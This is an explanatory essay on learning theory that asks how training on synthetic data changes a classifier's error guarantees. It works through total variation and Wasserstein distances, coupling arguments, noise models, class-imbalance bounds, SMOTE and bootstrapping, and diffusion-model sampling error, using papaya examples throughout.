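# Does training on synthetic data weaken a classifier's guarantees?

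## What does a classifier's guarantee promise, and where does synthetic data enter?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort photographs of skin lesions by diagnosis. In machine learning, a training algorithm picks the rule from labelled examples, and statistical learning theory provides bounds on how often the rule will be wrong on new inputs. These bounds usually assume that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will be used on.

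Synthetic data, labelled examples drawn from a generative model, breaks that assumption. A generative model is a program that has learned from a collection of images, texts or records to produce new ones like them. Synthetic examples are plentiful and often convincing, and they can replace records that can't be shared for privacy reasons. But they follow the model's distribution, which may not match that of real data.

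### Risk and excess risk

The widely used textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a traveller who arrives on an island and has to learn which papayas taste good. The traveller notes the colour and softness of some papayas and then eats them. Each one yields a labelled example (x, y), where x is the colour and softness and y is "tasty" or "not tasty". A classifier f predicts a taste for every possible x. The real distribution, P, gives the probability of each combination of x and y among the island's papayas. It covers both together because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different.

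A loss function scores each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f, written R_P(f), is its expected loss on a fresh example from P, so under the 0-1 loss it is the error rate. The traveller cannot compute the risk without knowing P, but can compute the average loss on the n papayas already eaten. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the classifier with the smallest average loss on those papayas.

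ERM can fail badly if it may choose any classifier. For example, it could choose a rule that repeats the recorded taste for any papaya identical to one in the notebook and answers "not tasty" for everything else. This rule makes no mistakes on the notebook, but if half of the island's papayas are tasty and exact repeats never occur, it is wrong half of the time in the market. The remedy is to fix a hypothesis class in advance, a set F of classifiers from which the algorithm must choose. For papayas, F might contain every rule that marks off a rectangle in the colour-softness plane and calls the papayas inside it tasty.

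A classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk of any classifier in F. Some authors instead subtract the Bayes risk, which is the risk of predicting the more likely label at every x and the lowest risk any classifier can have, inside or outside F.

### The training-time guarantee

A training-time guarantee bounds risk from two facts: how the training data arose, and which hypothesis class or algorithm was at work. In the standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the ERM classifier f̂ satisfies

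R_P(f̂) − min over f in F of R_P(f) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of F as the largest number of points that classifiers in F can label in every possible way. For rectangles in the plane, d is 4. Excess risk shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n.

The argument is simplest when F is finite. For a classifier f fixed before seeing any data, the n training losses are independent draws with mean R_P(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, their average differs from R_P(f) by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens for any of the |F| classifiers is therefore at most 2|F|·exp(−2nt²). If it happens for none, the classifier with the lowest training error has risk at most 2t above the lowest in F. Setting the probability bound to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least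 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most √(2·log(2|F|/δ)/n). With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.06, or six percentage points of error, and four times as many examples would reduce it to three points.

The origin of the data matters at one step of this argument, where the training losses have mean R_P(f) because the examples are independent draws from P. If the examples are instead independent draws from another distribution G, the same proof bounds the excess risk under G. A bound under P then requires a further fact relating G to P.

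Neural networks are usually trained on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove a similar bound for this case, with matched distributions, in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* One term in the bound falls as 1/√n, and another measures how far the best network in the class falls short. Both terms are under another square root, so the bound on the error above the Bayes risk can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4).

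Such bounds can require far more data than is available in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply the finite-class result crudely to a model with many parameters by counting every value that 64 bits can store for each one. By their formula, a network with a million parameters needs about 13 billion examples to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Sharper analyses exist, but Kua and Song (2026) note in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* that generalisation bounds are often vacuous on deep networks, and they use their own bound to explain trends rather than to guarantee a specific level of error. For large networks, then, the guarantee that synthetic data weakens is often already too loose to be of much practical use.

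### The held-out guarantee

Another way to bound risk is to run the finished classifier on real examples that played no part in training and count its mistakes. Because the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at these examples, Hoeffding's inequality needs to hold only for that one classifier, and there is no sum over F. The margin of error depends on the number of held-out examples and on δ, but not on the VC dimension, the training algorithm or the training set.

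So a held-out guarantee remains valid for a classifier that never saw a real example in training. It requires real labelled examples that are drawn from P and were not used in training, since a test on synthetic examples estimates the risk under G. It covers only the finished classifier and gives no assurance beforehand that training will produce a good one.

### Two distances between P and G

Let G be the synthetic distribution, which gives the probability that the generative model produces each labelled example. The total variation distance between P and G, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Levin (2010) illustrates it with two coins in the lecture slides *Coupling*. If one shows heads with probability 0.5 and the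 other with probability 0.6, then ε = 0.1.

The same slides define a coupling, a joint draw of two random variables that keeps each one's own distribution. If the two coins are tossed separately, they disagree half of the time. They can instead share a single random number between 0 and 1, with the first coin showing heads when the number is at most 0.5 and the second when it is at most 0.6. Each coin keeps its own odds, but they now disagree only when the number lands between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens one time in ten. The best coupling of any two distributions makes the draws differ with probability exactly ε. Real and synthetic training examples could therefore be paired so that a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs are identical. This is also why, under the 0-1 loss, a classifier's risk on P and its risk on G differ by at most ε.

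Total variation ignores how much the unequal pairs differ. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. A worked example in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) puts all of one distribution at the point 0 and all of the other at the point 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 10. If the second point moves to 0.001, the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.001. The total variation distance stays at 1 because, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes, two point masses always have total variation distance 1 unless they coincide.

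The same thing happens with distributions that, like most real data, are not concentrated at a single point. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which P is uniform along a vertical line segment and G is uniform along a copy shifted sideways by θ. The Wasserstein distance between them is |θ|, but the total variation distance is 1 for every nonzero θ, so two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance without overlapping at all. On a bounded space, however, convergence in total variation implies convergence in Wasserstein distance.

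Something similar may hold for image generators. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks produce each image from a short vector of random numbers. Odunlami and colleagues say the images these models can produce will most likely form a set of lower dimension than the real ones, like a sheet of paper inside a room. In that case G can give probability 1 to a set that P gives probability 0, and ε is 1 even if the images look good. Odunlami and colleagues consider this less clear for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, because the resulting distribution may have positive density everywhere.

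A milder failure is a missed region, a part of the input space with positive probability under P and zero probability under G. If 5% of the island's papayas are overripe and the generative model never produces an overripe one, the missed region has probability 0.05 under P, so ε is at least 0.05.

### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

G can differ from P in the inputs, in their labels, or in both. If the inputs follow a different distribution but the label rule (the probability of each label given x) is the same, the difference is called covariate shift. For example, a generative model might produce too many soft orange papayas but label each with its true taste. The label rule can also be wrong even when the inputs are right, as when a model produces the correct mix of papayas but labels some with a taste that such papayas do not have.

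The two faults can give the same ε but affect a classifier very differently. Suppose that colour and softness fully determine taste, and that half of the island's papayas are soft. A generative model G that makes 60% of them soft, with everything else correct, has ε = 0.1. A classifier with zero risk under G also has zero risk under P, because G still covers every kind of papaya. Now suppose the mix is correct but the model labels the overripe papayas, a tenth of the total, "tasty" when they are not. This also gives ε = 0.1, but a classifier that fits this G perfectly is wrong on one real papaya in ten, and more data from G will not correct the error.

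Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, make this separation in their analysis. Their bound on the difference in real-world risk between a classifier trained on synthetic data and one trained on real data has three components: the quality of the synthetic inputs, the accuracy of the estimated label rule, and whether the hypothesis class can represent the true rule. Odunlami and colleagues assume throughout that real and synthetic data share the same label rule, so their results cover only covariate shift.

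Label errors are easy to overlook because the usual measure of image quality can miss them. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained class-conditional diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. They then requested images of randomly chosen classes and used a separately trained classifier to check the results. The classifier's label matched the requested class for 94.1% of images when the training labels were clean, but for only 40.6% when half of them were wrong. Yet the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated with real images in the feature space of a neural network, stayed roughly stable. The absolute figures include the classifier's own mistakes, and uniformly random label errors are cruder than those in most real datasets, but a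 drop of more than fifty points is too large for either to explain.

### Where the labels come from

A generative model that supplies training data has to produce labeled examples, and the most common method is to choose the label first. Kua and Song train each of their generators to condition on the class label, so a request for class y returns an image x, and the pair (x, y) joins the training set. The person generating the data therefore also chooses how often each class appears, and this choice alone can move G away from P. One of Kua and Song's datasets, DermaMNIST, has 6,306 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, with 72 images in the rarest. They add the same number of synthetic images for every class, so the rarest class makes up about 1% of the real data and 14% of the synthetic data. This difference makes ε at least 0.13, even if the synthetic images have no flaws. Balancing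 the classes can still be sensible, because rare classes are often the ones that matter.

With text-to-image models, the label comes from the prompt, so an image generated from a request for a heron is labeled "heron". *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) treats such labels as accurate by construction and attributes the problem to the images, whose limited diversity and distance from the target dataset can lower a classifier's accuracy. Peng and Jin's findings suggest, however, that the label is accurate only when the model follows the prompt. Prompts also affect the images. According to *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), adding short descriptive captions to bare class names recovers part of the lost diversity, and newer text-to-image models need very detailed prompts before their output is useful for training.

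The other method starts from the input. A model generates x, or someone collects a real unlabelled x, and a labelling model then guesses y. If the inputs are real, covariate shift need not arise, and the mismatch is entirely in the label rule. Labelling mistakes tend to be systematic, because a model that mislabels one overripe papaya will probably mislabel the next.

### Three uses, and two kinds of generator

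Synthetic data can replace real data entirely. In the usual arrangement, described by Xu and colleagues, a data holder fits a generative model to a private dataset and releases only synthetic records. The standard check, "train on synthetic, test on real", is to train a classifier on those records and test it on real examples.

Synthetic data can also supplement real data. With n real and m synthetic examples, the synthetic share is c = m/(n+m), and the training set behaves like a sample from a mixture that draws from G with probability c and from P otherwise. The total variation distance between this mixture and P is c·ε, so a training set that is half synthetic has half the mismatch of a fully synthetic one. Kua and Song add between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images per real one, so c ranges from one sixth to eight ninths.

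Finally, synthetic data can enter through recursive training, which means training a model over several rounds on data that earlier versions of itself produced or labelled. This can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or diversity. Each round has its own G, and errors in one round may pass into the next.

In all of these uses, it matters what data the generative model was trained on. Some researchers fit it only to the classifier's own training set. Its samples then contain no information about P beyond what is in the n real examples and the assumptions built into the model's design. The samples also depend on the real examples, which breaks the independence half of the textbook assumption, and when n is small, G may be a poor copy of P. Other researchers use a model pretrained on a large outside collection, such as Stable Diffusion. This can add information that the training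 set lacks, but Kua and Song point out that it makes gains in accuracy harder to attribute. The gains may come from the outside data, since real images retrieved from the same pretraining collection can match or beat the synthetic ones.

An outside collection also has its own distribution, which is seldom P. According to *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), researchers mainly try to close that gap by fine-tuning the generative model towards the target data, conditioning it on real images, and engineering the prompts. These methods aim to bring G nearer to P, but none makes the two equal. The question is how much anyone can still guarantee about the risk under P of a classifier trained wholly or partly on data from G.

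## How does a gap between distributions become classifier error?

A coupling turns the distance between P and G into a limit on classifier error. Take any classifier f and any loss that lies between 0 and M. Draw a pair of labelled examples from the best coupling, so that one follows P and the other follows G. With probability 1 − ε the two are identical, and f has the same loss on both. With probability ε they differ, and the two losses can then be at most M apart. The average loss on the real example is R_P(f) and the average loss on the synthetic one is R_G(f), so

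|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ Mε

Kua and Song prove this risk-transfer inequality without a coupling. For any threshold t between 0 and M, the probability that the loss exceeds t differs by at most ε between P and G. Integrating this probability over t gives the average loss under each distribution, so the two averages differ by at most Mε.

The inequality holds for every classifier, including one that an algorithm selected using the data, and it does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class. The usual training-time bound is close to useless for a network with a million parameters, but the network's risk still rises by at most Mε when the distribution changes from G to P.

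### Three kinds of papaya

Suppose the island has only soft, firm and overripe papayas, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under P. The generative model produces them with probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and labels them all correctly. The event "overripe" has probability 0.1 under P and 0 under G, and no other event has a larger difference, so ε = 0.1. In the best coupling, we draw a papaya from P and keep it if it is soft or firm. If it is overripe, we replace it with a soft or a firm one with equal probability. This changes one draw in ten on average, and the result follows G.

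A classifier that is wrong only on overripe papayas has zero error under G and an error of 0.1 under P. This difference equals ε, so tightening the inequality requires further assumptions about the classifier or the distributions. For most classifiers, the difference is smaller. For example, one that is wrong only on soft papayas has an error of 0.55 under G and 0.5 under P, so the synthetic data slightly overstates its error.

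Kua and Song also use the inequality in reverse. We can't compute ε directly for images, but we can measure a classifier's error on real test images and on fresh synthetic ones. Apart from sampling error, the two errors differ by at most ε, so the largest difference over several classifiers is a lower bound on ε. How close this bound is to ε depends heavily on the classifiers chosen. In the papaya example, the classifier that is wrong on overripe fruit would give a difference of ε, and the one that is wrong on soft fruit would give only half of ε.

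### What the best synthetic classifier can lose

Training on synthetic data selects a classifier for its performance under G. Let f_G be the classifier in F with the lowest risk under G, and f_P the one with the lowest risk under P. Then

R_P(f_G) ≤ R_G(f_G) + Mε ≤ R_G(f_P) + Mε ≤ R_P(f_P) + 2Mε

The first and last steps apply the risk-transfer inequality. The middle step holds because no classifier in F has a lower risk under G than f_G. The excess risk of f_G is therefore at most 2Mε, or 2ε under the 0-1 loss. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the same argument for strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour in response to a classifier, and measures excess risk relative to the Bayes risk.

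The factor of two can be necessary. Suppose that all papayas look alike and 60% of them are tasty, but the generative model labels only 49.9% of them "tasty", so ε = 0.101. Under G, "not tasty" is the slightly better guess. Under P, that guess is wrong 60% of the time and the opposite guess is wrong 40% of the time, so the excess risk is 0.2, just below 2ε. The factor disappears when f_G makes no mistakes under G, because the first step of the chain alone then gives R_P(f_G) ≤ Mε. The example with three kinds of papaya is such a case, and the worst choice there increases the risk by 0.1.

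A finite synthetic sample adds the statistical term from the finite-class argument. Under the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ERM classifier trained on m synthetic examples has an excess risk under P of at most

√(2·log(2|F|/δ)/m) + 2ε

For a million classifiers with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.06 + 0.10 with 10,000 synthetic examples and about 0.006 + 0.10 with a million examples. Generating more data shrinks the first term, which is statistical, but doesn't change the second. This holds even though the generative model may have learned from real data, because once its training has fixed G, the synthetic examples are independent draws from G.

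Mixing in real data shrinks the term that remains. If a fraction c of the training data is synthetic, the mixture's total variation distance from P is c·ε, so repeating the argument with the mixture in place of G gives an excess risk of at most 2cMε, as Kua and Song show. At ε = 0.05 under the 0-1 loss, a half-synthetic training set gives an excess risk of at most 0.05 plus the statistical term.

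The excess risk can be far below this bound. If half of the papayas in the training set are real, about 5% of the set is overripe. With enough data, ERM will choose a classifier that labels the overripe papayas correctly, if F contains one. The excess risk is then zero, although the bound is 0.1.

*On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) splits the risk of a mixture into a real and a synthetic part, and bounds the gap between them by Wasserstein distances within each class. This bound can be small even when ε is 1. But it requires a loss that changes gradually with the input, and the 0-1 loss jumps at the boundary between predicted labels.

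### Coupling a whole training set

So far the coupling has paired one real example with one synthetic example, but it can also pair whole training sets. If we draw m independent pairs from the best coupling of P and G, the real examples form one training set and the synthetic examples form another.

The simplest argument from these pairs uses the probability that the two sets are identical, which is (1 − ε)^m. When they are identical, an algorithm run with the same random seed returns the same classifier from both. If the algorithm has a guarantee on real data that fails with probability at most δ, the same guarantee holds on synthetic data and fails with probability at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^m. This works for any algorithm, including a neural network whose training nobody can analyse. But at ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the added failure probability is 63%, and reducing it to 1% would require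 an ε of about 0.00001. The guarantee also gets worse with more data, when a learning guarantee should get better.

In general, no better coupling of the two sets avoids this. If G misses a region that has probability 0.001 under P, a real sample of 1,000 contains an example from that region with probability 63%, and a synthetic sample never does. Other gaps of the same size have a much smaller effect. Two coins that show heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501 also have ε = 0.001. Over 1,000 tosses, their expected numbers of heads differ by only one, while the number of heads typically varies by about 16. Some coupling makes the two sequences identical about 97% of the time.

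The same expression appears in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether human experts know something that an algorithm's inputs do not contain. The test swaps the experts' predictions within L pairs of similar cases and checks whether accuracy falls. Because the paired cases are only similar, the bound on the false-alarm rate includes a term 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where ε measures how far the pairs are from being interchangeable. The bound weakens as L grows.

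A better use of the pairs is to count how many differ. At ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, one pair differs on average, and the probability that more than four differ is below 0.4%. Changing four of 1,000 examples moves the training error of every classifier in F by at most 0.4 percentage points. So if at most four pairs differ, the ERM classifier trained on the synthetic set has an error on the matching real set at most 0.8 points above the lowest in F. The standard theory for real samples then bounds the gap between error on that set and error on the real distribution. As m grows, the share of differing pairs approaches ε, so the bound on excess error becomes 2ε plus the usual statistical term.

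The counting argument works because ERM depends on the data only through average losses, which change little when a few examples change. Other algorithms may be more sensitive. For example, if an algorithm returns a good classifier when the training set contains an overripe papaya and a bad classifier otherwise, changing a single example could change which one it returns. Bounds for such algorithms need a further assumption, such as a limit on how much one training example can affect the result.

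### Synthetic data as corrupted data

Counting the pairs that differ makes a synthetic training set look like a real one that somebody has tampered with. Learning theorists have studied tampering since the 1980s. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare two standard models of it:

- Under malicious noise at rate η, each example independently has a probability η of falling into the hands of an adversary, who may replace it with anything.
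- Under nasty noise at rate η, the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples has the same distribution as under malicious noise.

For deterministic classifiers, and under mild conditions on the hypothesis class, the lowest error a learner can guarantee at noise rate η is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise. At η = 0.1, these are about 0.11 and 0.2.

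Synthetic data resembles nasty noise more closely than malicious noise, because the examples that the coupling replaces are not a random subset. Among 1,000 real papayas, about 100 are overripe, and the coupling replaces exactly those. A malicious adversary at rate 0.1 would control about 100 papayas chosen at random, roughly 10 of them overripe, and would have to plant mislabelled overripe papayas to outnumber the 90 overripe ones that remain. A nasty adversary can remove every overripe papaya. A nasty adversary at rate ε can reproduce the effect of any generative model at total variation distance ε, by replacing the examples that the coupling would replace. A learner that withstands nasty noise at rate ε therefore also withstands training on G, and the 2η limit matches the 2ε bound.

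The analogy is loose in other ways. An adversary chooses the most harmful replacements, whereas a generative model isn't designed to, so synthetic data may do much less damage than the noise rate allows. Blanc and colleagues also assume that a function in a known class labels the clean examples perfectly, which is true of few real datasets. The clean majority exists only in the coupling, since the model generated all of the synthetic examples. If ε is close to 1, the coupling leaves hardly any of them unchanged, however realistic they look.

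Searching the whole hypothesis class for the classifier that agrees best with the data achieves an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise, but this search is usually too slow to run. Blanc and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, then for any constant r there is a hypothesis class that fast algorithms can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, with uniformly distributed inputs. For the same class, no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at the much lower rate η/r. They built these classes for the proof, and nothing suggests that photographs or medical records behave this way. Still, the 2ε bound applies to the best classifier on the synthetic data, which a practical algorithm may not find.

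### Rare classes

Total variation distance can be small even when the generative model fails completely on one class. If P and G have the same class proportions, one can draw the label first and then couple the real and synthetic inputs within that class. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) uses this construction to show that a model trained on a fitted distribution does nearly as well as possible on the true one. The overall distance ε is the average of the distances within each class, weighted by class frequency. The rarest class in DermaMNIST contains about 1% of the skin lesions, so a generator that got this class entirely wrong and the rest right would have an ε of about 0.01. A classifier trained on its output could misdiagnose every lesion in that class.

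One remedy is to evaluate the classifier on a distribution that gives rare classes more weight. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, do this for two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate transactions. They call the share of the common class π₀ and evaluate classifiers under a balanced distribution Q, which gives each class probability one half and keeps the distribution of inputs within each class the same as under P.

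The choice of distribution strongly affects how many rare cases the best classifier misses. Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed in each class, with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart. If 90% of cases belong to the common class, the classifier with the lowest possible error under P misses about 96% of the rare cases, by Xia and Klusowski's formula. The best classifier under Q misses about 31%.

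To train for Q, they analyse a procedure that many practitioners already use:

1. Fit a generative model to the real inputs of the rare class.
2. Draw m synthetic inputs from it and label them all "rare".
3. Choose the classifier in F with the lowest average loss on the n real and m synthetic examples together.

Adding m = (2π₀ − 1)·n synthetic examples makes the two classes equal in size in expectation. If 900 of 1,000 real examples are in the common class, m is 800.

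Let ε₁ be the total variation distance between the real and synthetic inputs of the rare class. Xia and Klusowski's first theorem assumes that the best possible predictor for Q belongs to F and that the loss lies between −b and b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk under Q is at most

12·Rad(Q) + 4b·ε₁ + 28b·|n·π₀/(n+m) − 1/2| + (14·√(2·log(4/δ)) + 36)·b/√(n+m)

Rad(Q) is the Rademacher complexity of F on n + m examples from Q. It measures how closely the losses of classifiers in F can follow random plus and minus signs, so it is larger for more flexible classes. For a smooth class with p parameters, it falls roughly as √(p/(n+m)). The table gives each term for 1,000 real and 800 synthetic examples, with b = 1 and δ = 0.05.

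| Term | What it accounts for | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 12·Rad(Q) | Learning from a finite sample of Q | About 0.9 for ten parameters, taking Rad(Q) as √(p/(n+m)) |
| 4b·ε₁ | Synthetic inputs that differ from real ones | 0.2 at ε₁ = 0.05 |
| 28b·\|n·π₀/(n+m) − 1/2\| | Classes that are still out of balance | 0 with 800 synthetic examples, 0.8 with 700 |
| The term in b/√(n+m) | Bad luck in the draw | 1.8 |

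### How the coupling enters the proof

As in ordinary learning theory, the proof starts by bounding the excess risk of the ERM classifier by twice the largest difference, over F, between a classifier's average training loss and its risk under Q. Xia and Klusowski then use the coupling to get a bound in terms of Q alone, so that it can be compared with what real balanced data would achieve. A standard analysis would instead measure the complexity of F on the synthetic distribution.

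The proof pairs each synthetic input with a partner that follows the real distribution of the rare class and differs from the synthetic input with probability ε₁. As in the papaya example, the partner is the synthetic input itself where the real distribution gives that input enough probability, and otherwise a draw from the part of the real distribution that the model undersupplies. The partners are only used in the proof, so nobody needs to compute them or know the real distribution.

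Replacing a synthetic input with its partner changes the loss on that example only if the two differ, and then by at most 2b. The number of differing pairs follows a binomial distribution with mean m·ε₁, so the average training loss changes by at most about 2b·ε₁. The factor of two from ERM raises this bound to about 4b·ε₁.

Because the generative model learned from the real examples, Xia and Klusowski worry that the partners may depend on those examples too. They introduce another set of rare-class inputs, independent of everything else, and bound the difference between this set and the partners. This seems unnecessary, because the partners follow the same real distribution whatever the real examples were, and are therefore independent of those examples. Dropping this step would cut the factor in front of Rad(Q) from 12 to 4.

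### How loose the constants are

Xia and Klusowski say that their constants are not sharp, and the example confirms this. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, excess risk cannot exceed 1, yet the term for an unlucky sample is 1.8 by itself. That term falls to 0.05 only with about 2.4 million examples. Even then, the term 4b·ε₁ adds 0.2 if ε₁ is 0.05.

Half of that 0.2 is an artifact of the proof. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the theorem with b = 1, but subtracting one half from it changes neither the best classifier nor any classifier's excess risk. The shifted loss lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so b = 1/2 and the term is 0.1. In general, a loss in an interval of width M can be shifted so that b = M/2, and 4b·ε₁ becomes 2M·ε₁, the same form as the bound for purely synthetic data.

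The proof also replaces the synthetic share c = m/(n+m) with 1. In the example, c is 800/1,800, or 0.44, and keeping it reduces the term to 0.044. When the synthetic examples exactly balance two classes, c is always below one half, so replacing it with 1 more than doubles the term. The theorem is best read as showing that the error added by transfer grows in proportion to ε₁, with a constant several times smaller than the stated one.

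### When small mismatches cost less

Under stronger assumptions, the error added by the gap can shrink faster than ε₁. Xia and Klusowski's second theorem requires that the loss change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the prediction, and that the risk under Q rise at least quadratically as predictions move away from the best ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks, meets these requirements if the classifiers in F never predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With real data, such assumptions improve the squared prediction error of a smooth class with p parameters from order √(p/n) to order p/n. For 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is a drop from about 0.03 to 0.001.

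This proof writes the mismatch as a reweighting of inputs under Q and multiplies the size of the reweighting by the distance between the trained predictor and the best one. A mismatched input therefore adds little to the bound if the two predictors already agree there, whereas the coupling argument adds the full 2b for every differing pair.

The theorem measures the mismatch by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average over real rare-class inputs of the squared relative error in the synthetic density. Suppose the synthetic density is 10% too high at some inputs and 10% too low at all the others. Then ε₁ is 0.05 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.01. The bound on the squared prediction error contains a multiple of 0.01, whereas the first theorem would give a multiple of 0.05. If the density errors halve, this term falls to a quarter of its size, while the first theorem's term falls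 to a half.

The chi-squared divergence can penalize a model far more for generating unrealistic inputs than for missing real ones. Missing a region that holds a tenth of the real probability adds only 0.1 to the divergence. But if the model gives any probability to rare-class inputs that never occur in the real rare class, such as fraud records that only a legitimate customer could produce, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A few such records would barely change the total variation distance.

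### Copied data and total variation

The simplest way to enlarge a rare class is bootstrapping, which draws copies of its real examples at random. If the inputs are continuous, a copy exactly matches a recorded example with probability 1, while a new real input does so with probability 0. So ε₁ is 1, and the first theorem's term for the mismatch is 4b, which is too large to give a useful limit. Yet copying the rare examples amounts to giving each of them more weight, and there is no reason to expect that to do serious harm.

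Xia and Klusowski handle this case by replacing ε₁ in the proof with the largest gap, over classifiers in F, between the average loss on the synthetic distribution and the average loss on the real rare class. When the synthetic examples are copies, this is the gap between an average over the n₁ real rare examples and its true mean, which ordinary learning theory already controls. They show that bootstrapping does no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than ERM on 2n₁ real examples from Q. With 100 rare examples, this corresponds to 200 balanced ones.

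The same method gives a weaker result for SMOTE, a popular alternative. SMOTE picks a real rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the rare class, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them. If the loss changes gradually with the input and the inputs are bounded, the guarantee is the same as for bootstrapping, except for an added term of order n₁^(−1/d), where n₁ is the number of rare examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For 100 rare examples, n₁^(−1/d) is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.63 in ten. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, and the line between two real examples may pass through places where real ones seldom occur.

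A larger upper bound does not prove that SMOTE performs worse, so Xia and Klusowski ran simulations. They drew both classes from bell-shaped distributions with centres one unit apart, put 90% of the cases in the common class, and trained logistic regression after SMOTE and after bootstrapping. Their theory predicts that the ratio of SMOTE's excess risk to bootstrapping's grows as n₁^(1/2 − 1/d). In ten dimensions, this expression is about 6 for 100 rare examples and 16 for 1,000. In the simulations, the ratio rose with the dimension, and in moderately high dimensions it also rose with the sample size. SMOTE had the larger excess risk in virtually every run. The simulations cover one simple classifier on artificial data and do not test the term in ε₁, which is uninformative for both methods.

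One can sometimes handle a rare class without synthetic data by training on the original data and then correcting the predicted probabilities for the change in class proportions. The formula requires only π₀. Xia and Klusowski's guarantee for this correction is weaker when the rare class is very small. In simple parametric models, the correction's error is larger than that of rebalancing by a factor of about 1/√(1 − π₀), or roughly 3 when 10% of cases are rare.

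Another option is to discard common examples until the classes balance. With 100 rare and 900 common examples, this leaves 200, the same number as in the bootstrapping guarantee, and the two guarantees match up to logarithmic factors. Xia and Klusowski recommend discarding when computation is limited and copying when data is scarce, because copying keeps the other 800 real examples in the training set.

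## How far are synthetic samples from real ones?

The bound of 2ε on excess risk is useful only if ε is small, since it allows any error once ε reaches 0.5. We can't compute ε for photographs or medical records because we don't know P. Statistical theory gives upper bounds on ε that depend on how many real examples the generative model learned from, and programs that try to tell real examples from synthetic ones give lower bounds.

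### Learning a smooth density

The classical way to build a generative model is to estimate the density of the real inputs and then sample from the estimate. Xia and Klusowski quote the standard rate for this approach. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and their density is smooth enough to have β derivatives. With n real examples, the expected total variation distance between the estimate and the truth is at most a constant times

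n^(−β/(2β+d))

With 10,000 examples, β = 2 and a constant of 1, this is about 0.27 in ten dimensions and 0.84 in a hundred. Halving the distance takes 128 times as many examples in ten dimensions and about 4.5 quadrillion times as many in a hundred. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels.

Wu and Cai (2026) recount in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* that diffusion models need on the order of ε^(−(d+2β)/β) training examples to come within ε of a smooth density. This is the same rate solved for n, and no method can beat it for all smooth densities by more than logarithmic factors. A small ε therefore requires real data with more structure than smoothness.

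### Errors in a diffusion sampler

Training a diffusion model involves adding Gaussian noise to real images in T small steps until only noise remains. The sampler starts from pure noise and reverses these steps. Each reverse step uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images and points towards more probable ones. A neural network estimates the score at every noise level.

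Li and Yan (2024), in *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions*, prove that the widely used DDPM sampler satisfies

ε ≤ C · (d·log³T/T + s·√(log T))

where C is a constant and s is the root-mean-square error of the estimated scores, averaged over the noise levels. Their only condition on the data is that the inputs have a finite average size, which may be as large as any fixed power of T.

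The term with d is the discretisation error. In the exact reverse process the score changes continuously, whereas the sampler holds it fixed during each step. Using more steps makes each one shorter and reduces the error. For CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 steps, however, d/T is already about 3 even without the logarithms, so the bound is uninformative.

The term with s is the score error, and extra steps do not reduce it. At T = 1,000 and C = 1, s must be at most 0.019 to keep this term below 0.05. The true score of a pure-noise image with 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55, so the network can be off by only about one part in 3,000. We cannot read s from the training loss, because the network learns from noisy targets that equal the true score only on average. Minimizing that loss would not help either, because a perfectly trained diffusion model would reproduce its training set,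 according to Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, and copies have ε = 1 if the real inputs are continuous.

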